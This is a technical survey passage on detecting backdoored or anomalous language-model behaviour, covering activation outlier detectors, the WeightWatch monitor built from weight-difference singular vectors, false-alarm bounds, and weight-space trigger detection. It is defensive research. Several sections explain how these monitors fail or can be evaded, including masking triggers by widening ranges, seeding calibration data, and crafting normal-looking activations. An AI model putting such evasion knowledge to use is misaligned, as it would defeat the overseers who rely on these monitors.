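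Access to the unlabelled test inputs helped in some cases but not all. A detector that looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones averaged 0.936 on Mistral and reached 0.975 on sentiment, but it scored only 0.637 on Mistral's science questions and 0.538 on Llama's city populations.

Using several detectors at once can add little. Mahalanobis distance on activations had results that correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, so the two mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.60 with an attribution detector, but simply joining the activations and attributions did not improve detection.

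### Why some quirks were invisible

Success depended mostly on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this in each layer as

separation = squared distance between the two averages / total variance

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Low separation explains the failures but can't predict them in practice, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging because Llama was clearly quirky on some tasks where detection failed. The group gave the work a lower priority afterwards.

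The detectors also did not specifically find wrong answers. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.828 for questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. Detectors separated the two roles almost perfectly on modular addition, even though Mistral had not properly learned the quirk for that task. They probably responded to the difference in context, whether or not it changed the answer.

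Johnston and colleagues report no false positive rates. If the scores for ordinary and anomalous inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 20% of anomalies. If one input in 10,000 were anomalous, a million inputs would then produce about 20 correct flags and 10,000 false ones.

### Harmless changes in the input

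A new topic or language also changes a model's activations, and this change can easily be larger than the one caused by harmful behaviour. In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated, normally distributed neurons, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² averages 4,096 for trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of about 90. If text in a new language shifts every neuron by half a standard deviation, d² rises by 1,024 and the detector flags practically every input in that language. A harmful behaviour that shifts 20 neurons by three standard deviations each raises d² by only 180.

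As with the backdoor detectors, a detector can have a high AUC even if its threshold is useless. Suppose trusted inputs score about 60, Alice's hard questions about 80 and Bob's about 95, with little variation within each group. The AUC would be nearly 1, but a threshold of 66, based on the trusted inputs, would flag every hard question, Alice's as well as Bob's. The quirky-model experiments measure how well detectors rank inputs after a shift in difficulty, but not how many harmless inputs they would flag.

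In two of the tasks, the shift was larger than intended. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's city-population questions had a similar reversal. Detection on Mistral was poor for the science questions but nearly perfect for city populations, so a large shift does not always lead to a poor ranking.

Reference values from another model can also be misleading. EleutherAI trained a normalizing flow, a network that transforms activations to fit a simple known distribution, on activations from the original Llama 3.1. Scoring the quirky models' transformed activations against that distribution gave an average AUC of only 0.581. Re-estimating the mean and covariance from trusted inputs raised it to 0.737, about the same as without the flow. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or the new prompts had shifted the activations.

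The closest recent evidence on false alarms comes from a different kind of monitor. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests alarms based on the scores of safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. In 694 of 800 test cases (86.8%), the alarm sounded after the inputs changed and stayed silent on a matching stream that did not change. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers, counting only alarms that sounded when the inputs had not changed. For a detector of harmful behaviour, alarms caused by harmless changes would also be false, so high sensitivity to changes in the inputs would be a drawback.

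Training on labelled examples can teach a detector to ignore some harmless differences. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, trained classifiers on activation features from normal and abnormal queries. They report average accuracies of 97.43% for jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), 91.96% for backdoors and 82.69% for false statements. However, labels help only if the normal and abnormal examples are otherwise alike. The paper's example pairs a normal query about making a website with an attack about making a bomb, so a classifier could partly be detecting the topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that even trained activation classifiers perform poorly when inputs change to long documents or conversations with several turns.

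None of these studies measures how often an activation outlier test gives a false alarm when only the topic or language changes. A tester would have to measure this on harmless inputs from each new setting before relying on the threshold. An attacker can also design inputs whose activations look normal, so an unflagged input may still be unsafe.

Adding more topics and languages to the trusted inputs would reduce false alarms, but the larger covariance would make real anomalies harder to detect. Separate reference values for each language would avoid this, but a full covariance matrix of the size above would then require more than 4,096 trusted inputs per language. A tester can also measure activations only along a few chosen directions, such as ones derived from changes in the weights, so that most harmless variation doesn't affect the score.

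## Monitoring fine-tuned models along directions of weight change

Many people fine-tune open models and publish the results without the training data. A tester can still see exactly what changed by subtracting the original model's weights from the new ones. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this difference to build a monitor called WeightWatch. It uses the weight changes to choose a limited set of directions in the residual stream, then flags inputs whose activations lie unusually far along any of them. Unlike a Mahalanobis detector, which responds to unusual activations in every direction, WeightWatch checks only the chosen directions.

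### Singular vectors of a weight difference

Let ΔW be a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before it. For any input x, the new matrix gives an output that differs from the old one by ΔW x. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts, ordered from the largest singular value σ to the smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v by adding a multiple of one output direction u. The singular value σ sets the strength of the response. The patterns v are called right singular vectors, and the directions u are called left singular vectors.

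Suppose fine-tuning adds (3, −0.4) to the first row of a 2 × 2 weight matrix and (4, 0.3) to the second. The output for the input (1, 0) then changes by (3, 4), which is 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The output for (0, 1) changes by (−0.4, 0.3), which is 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6). The singular values of the weight change are 5 and 0.5, and its left singular vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). For most inputs, the output changes mainly along (0.6, 0.8), so a monitor limited to one direction should use that one.

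Zhong and Raghunathan give a simplified explanation of why a planted behaviour should produce a large singular value. If gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a matrix for one fixed input v, each step adds a column vector multiplied by vᵀ, so any number of steps adds up to a single rank-one matrix, u vᵀ. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned example, so its contributions should build up in a similar way. Real training uses many different inputs, so this argument is only an intuition.

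### A range for every direction

WeightWatch applies the decomposition to the attention-output and down-projection matrices, because these write to the residual stream. Their left singular vectors are therefore directions in that stream. The monitor works as follows:

1. Take the top 20 left singular vectors of both weight differences in every layer. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 of these directions.
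2. Run ordinary traffic through the fine-tuned model. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the layer's activation vector a and each direction u, which is (a · u) / ‖a‖ because u has length 1. Record the lowest and highest values for each direction.
3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens has a similarity more than 0.01 outside the recorded range for any direction.
4. After a flag, widen the range to include the new value.

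Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, so the ranges avoid one problem of absolute cut-offs. But the similarities are usually small. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the tolerance of 0.01 for numerical errors is not negligible.

The monitor requires little computation. In a layer with about 200 million weights, comparing a token's activations with 40 directions adds less than 0.1% to the layer's arithmetic.

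### The false-alarm bound

The range rule's false positive rate has a bound that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. This bound requires only that ordinary texts be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

1. For one direction, score each text by its highest similarity at any token. Among n texts, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the newest one sets a new maximum with probability at most 1/n.
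2. By the same argument, it sets a new minimum with probability at most 1/n. The probability that it falls outside the range is therefore at most 2/n.
3. With t directions, the probability that at least one range flags the text is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2t/n.

For 1,280 directions, the bound reaches 1% when n is 256,000. The implementation skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. This gives 2,320 ranges for a 32-layer model, so guaranteeing 1% would take 464,000 samples.

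Zhong and Raghunathan used far fewer in their backdoor experiments. They took 50,000 samples from WildChat and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, and used 90% of them to set the ranges and the rest to measure false positives. With 45,000 samples and 1,280 directions, the bound is 5.7%. The observed false positive rate averaged between 0.20% and 0.70% across the nine setups, and no model exceeded 0.98%.

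The bound is loose because it counts every direction separately. An unusual text can fall outside the ranges for many directions at once but still counts as one flagged text. The tolerance also prevents flags for values just outside a range.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the flag rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as the bound predicts. The paper plots the rate beside two reference curves, 200/n and 500/n, which give 0.4% and 1.1% at 45,000 samples. A monitor that followed these curves would keep raising false alarms, though less and less often, with about 460 to 1,150 between 45,000 and 450,000 samples.

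The guarantee no longer holds if the traffic changes. Longer texts also have more tokens, so they have more chances to set a record, and most of the calibration runs generated only 50 tokens. Two checks on other harmless inputs gave encouraging results, though neither included long documents. The average false positive rate was between 0.07% and 0.39% on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and individual models had rates of 0.1% to 1.3% on prompts from a third collection of chats.

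### Backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B

The backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Ten came from earlier work, five trained with LoRA and five with poisoned reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the others by updating all the weights. In the table, a prompt counts as flagged if the monitor reacts before the model starts its answer, and a completion counts as flagged if the monitor reacts by the end of the answer. The detection rates are for a trigger's first appearance, before it has widened any range.

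| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Phrase giving the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Phrase about OpenAI | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
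| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in nine setups, but the rate in one of the nine was 67%. They attribute the lower rate to two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration chats. When they trained a replacement model with three rarer trigger words, the share of prompts flagged rose to 53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only to 70%, so common trigger words explain little of the shortfall. Both completion rates are close to two thirds, as they would be if the monitor missed one trigger in three, but the paper does not report results for each trigger.

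Zhong and Raghunathan also tested how detection changes during fine-tuning, using checkpoints of the fully fine-tuned models taken 100 steps apart. The backdoors matured at around step 250. With a one-word trigger, the monitor already caught every triggered prompt at step 100. With two alternative triggers, it caught 65% to 100% of completions at steps 100 and 200, and all of them from step 300 onwards. Each checkpoint needs its own directions and ranges because its ΔW is different.

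### Comparison with other detectors

Methods that look for structure in activations alone struggle when triggers are rare. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to activations from one of the poisoned models. It separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. The twelfth singular vector of the weight change in one early attention-output matrix separated them cleanly, whether or not the request was harmful. A monitor that kept only the top few singular vectors of each matrix would have missed this direction.

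They also compared WeightWatch with two other detectors on the five models trained with reinforcement learning:

- BEAT, an existing method that needs no access to the weights, relies on the fact that a harmful request followed by a trigger no longer gets a refusal.
- The activation-difference norm runs both the original and the fine-tuned model on a prompt and measures the distance between their middle-layer activations. Its cut-off is the 98th percentile for 5,000 ordinary prompts.

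The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each method caught. The percentages in the headings are false positive rates on ordinary chats.

| Model | WeightWatch (under 2%) | Activation-difference norm (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.72% | 97.44% | 1.92% | 63.58% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.49% | 0.32% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.50% | 31.95% | 97.76% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.76% | 2.88% | 26.84% |
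| 5 | 100% | 19.81% | 7.99% | 43.45% |

BEAT's poor results depend partly on the comparison set. Its developers measured false positives on 100 short prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used a broad mix of chats that included jailbreaks and instructions. An ordinary instruction such as "summarize the passage above" can also stop the model from refusing, because the model then summarizes the harmful text instead of obeying it. Keeping false positives at 2% on this mix requires a much stricter cut-off.

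The activation-difference norm also wrongly flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger, and in three of the five models it flagged more of these than of the triggered ones. Safety training and poisoning both change how a model processes harmful requests, and a single distance combines the two effects. Separate directions can distinguish them, as the twelfth singular vector did. However, the results tables omit WeightWatch's own flag rate on harmful prompts without a trigger, so they do not show how well all the directions together separate the two effects.

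### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether WeightWatch could detect questions about the removed material in three unlearned models. It flagged 91.00% of completions in a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.42% in one trained to block harmful content. In a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.21%. False positive rates ranged from 0.74% to 1.79%.

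Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges on about 30,000 conversations after removing those about the unlearned topics. Normal traffic would contain questions about Harry Potter, which would widen the ranges and make later questions about it harder to detect. In a separate test, they left the chats unfiltered and collected the conversations that set the extremes. "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of these for the model trained to forget the books, and in at most four for each of five other models. The directions therefore respond to the topic, but an automatic alarm would stop flagging such questions once the ranges included them.

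### Audits of released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the extremes to study what fine-tuning had changed in three ordinary chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same million conversations through each model. For every direction, they gave GPT-5.1 ten conversations from each end of the range and asked for a summary of at most ten words, then counted keywords in the summaries.

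| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences match the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But OLMo used emojis more often than Llama despite having one emoji direction to Llama's two, so small counts do not reliably predict behaviour.

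The number of directions whose summaries mention a topic is also a poor measure of how much training data covered it. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and about 0.1% of it concerned Midjourney, which appeared in the summaries for three directions. Politics made up 2% to 4% of the data but appeared in no summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a topic can be in the data without changing the model much.

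A single direction can also respond to several unrelated things. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations at one extreme were political essays in Chinese, and most of the others were about programming or Japanese. An auditor who read only the top conversation might have thought the direction was political.

In these models, the top directions mostly reflect ordinary fine-tuning, such as learning to refuse or translate. An extreme value therefore means an input strongly engages something fine-tuning changed, which may be harmless. The audit also cannot reveal a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger.

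### Without a base model, and after a first flag

WeightWatch needs the model from just before the fine-tuning under investigation. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the earlier model's weights. In the five reinforcement learning models, the monitor then flagged 7%, 100%, 45%, 43% and 100% of triggered completions, at a false positive rate of about 10%. The 7% rate is no better than chance. They suspect that random values left over from the start of training obscure the learned changes.

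Because of the widening rule, the monitor can miss triggered prompts after it detects the first one. Suppose a direction's range is −0.12 to 0.18 and a triggered prompt has a similarity of 0.35. The monitor flags the prompt and extends the range to 0.35. If the next triggered prompt has a similarity of 0.34 and stays within the range for every other direction, the monitor does not flag it. One triggered text in the calibration data would have the same effect, which is a simple form of masking.

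Widening the range only after a person has judged the flagged input harmless would prevent repeats of a harmful input from passing, provided the person judged correctly. The false-alarm bound would still hold, because every harmless value would still enter the range. The review would take the person's time, and flagged inputs would have to wait for a decision.

Dropping the most extreme calibration values would also help against a few hidden triggers, but it would cause many more false alarms. If the monitor ignored the highest and lowest 0.01% of values in each direction, a harmless text would have a 0.02% chance of falling outside the range for any given direction. Across 1,280 directions, its chance of causing a false alarm would be at most about 26%. Zhong and Raghunathan did this in the experiment without a base model, which partly explains its 10% false positive rate.

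### Narrow test models and missing controls

The backdoored models may have been unusually easy to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan trained all the weights on 1,252 examples, half of which contained the trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can reveal. A backdoor in a small part of a large and varied training set might leave a weaker trace.

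In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) raise the same concern about their own experiments, where 20% to 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. With a smaller share, the top singular vectors might describe only the legitimate part of the fine-tuning. For the LoRA models, however, the top 20 vectors capture the whole change, because the usual recipe for these backdoors uses rank 8 and each ΔW therefore has at most eight singular values above rounding error.

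Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same kind of directions to investigate backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, though they did not rerun the monitor. They translated the top four left singular vectors of each matrix into ranked lists of words, which requires no triggered input. In a model that talks about whales when its input contains a trigger, a whale word ranked 28th when they applied the model's output layer directly to the vectors, and first when they also estimated how later layers would transform each direction. With this estimate, a word related to the hidden behaviour ranked among the first ten in 11 of 12 test settings.

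They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the words for the hidden behaviour did not rank highly in the controls. But for a LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as highly in the control. The weight difference showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. WeightWatch's backdoor experiments had no such controls, so they don't show how often it would flag a string that appeared in the fine-tuning data but did nothing.

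### Comparing weight changes across models

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a different comparison set to look for the trigger itself. Khilar measures how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then converts the result to a standard score, using clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model as the reference. Five such versions are enough. Standardizing is essential because the raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, which means they mostly reflected the base model rather than the fine-tuning.

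For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar does not claim that this works for models much larger than a billion parameters. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the attack working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the backdoor rather than the weights that make it work.

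Differences in training settings between the suspect and reference models caused false alarms here too, with the method flagging two of six clean models. Rescaling each weight difference to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor.

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* uses only the singular values of an adapter, and flags those whose values are unusually concentrated or otherwise unusually distributed. It does not require running the model. Khilar reports that detection of poisoned adapters from their weights has reached an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, and that the thresholds did not transfer.

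None of these methods is secure against an attacker who knows how it works. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this for WeightWatch, and Khilar built attacks that defeated the token ranking without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that weight comparisons and activation comparisons each catch some backdoors that the other misses, so they recommend using both.
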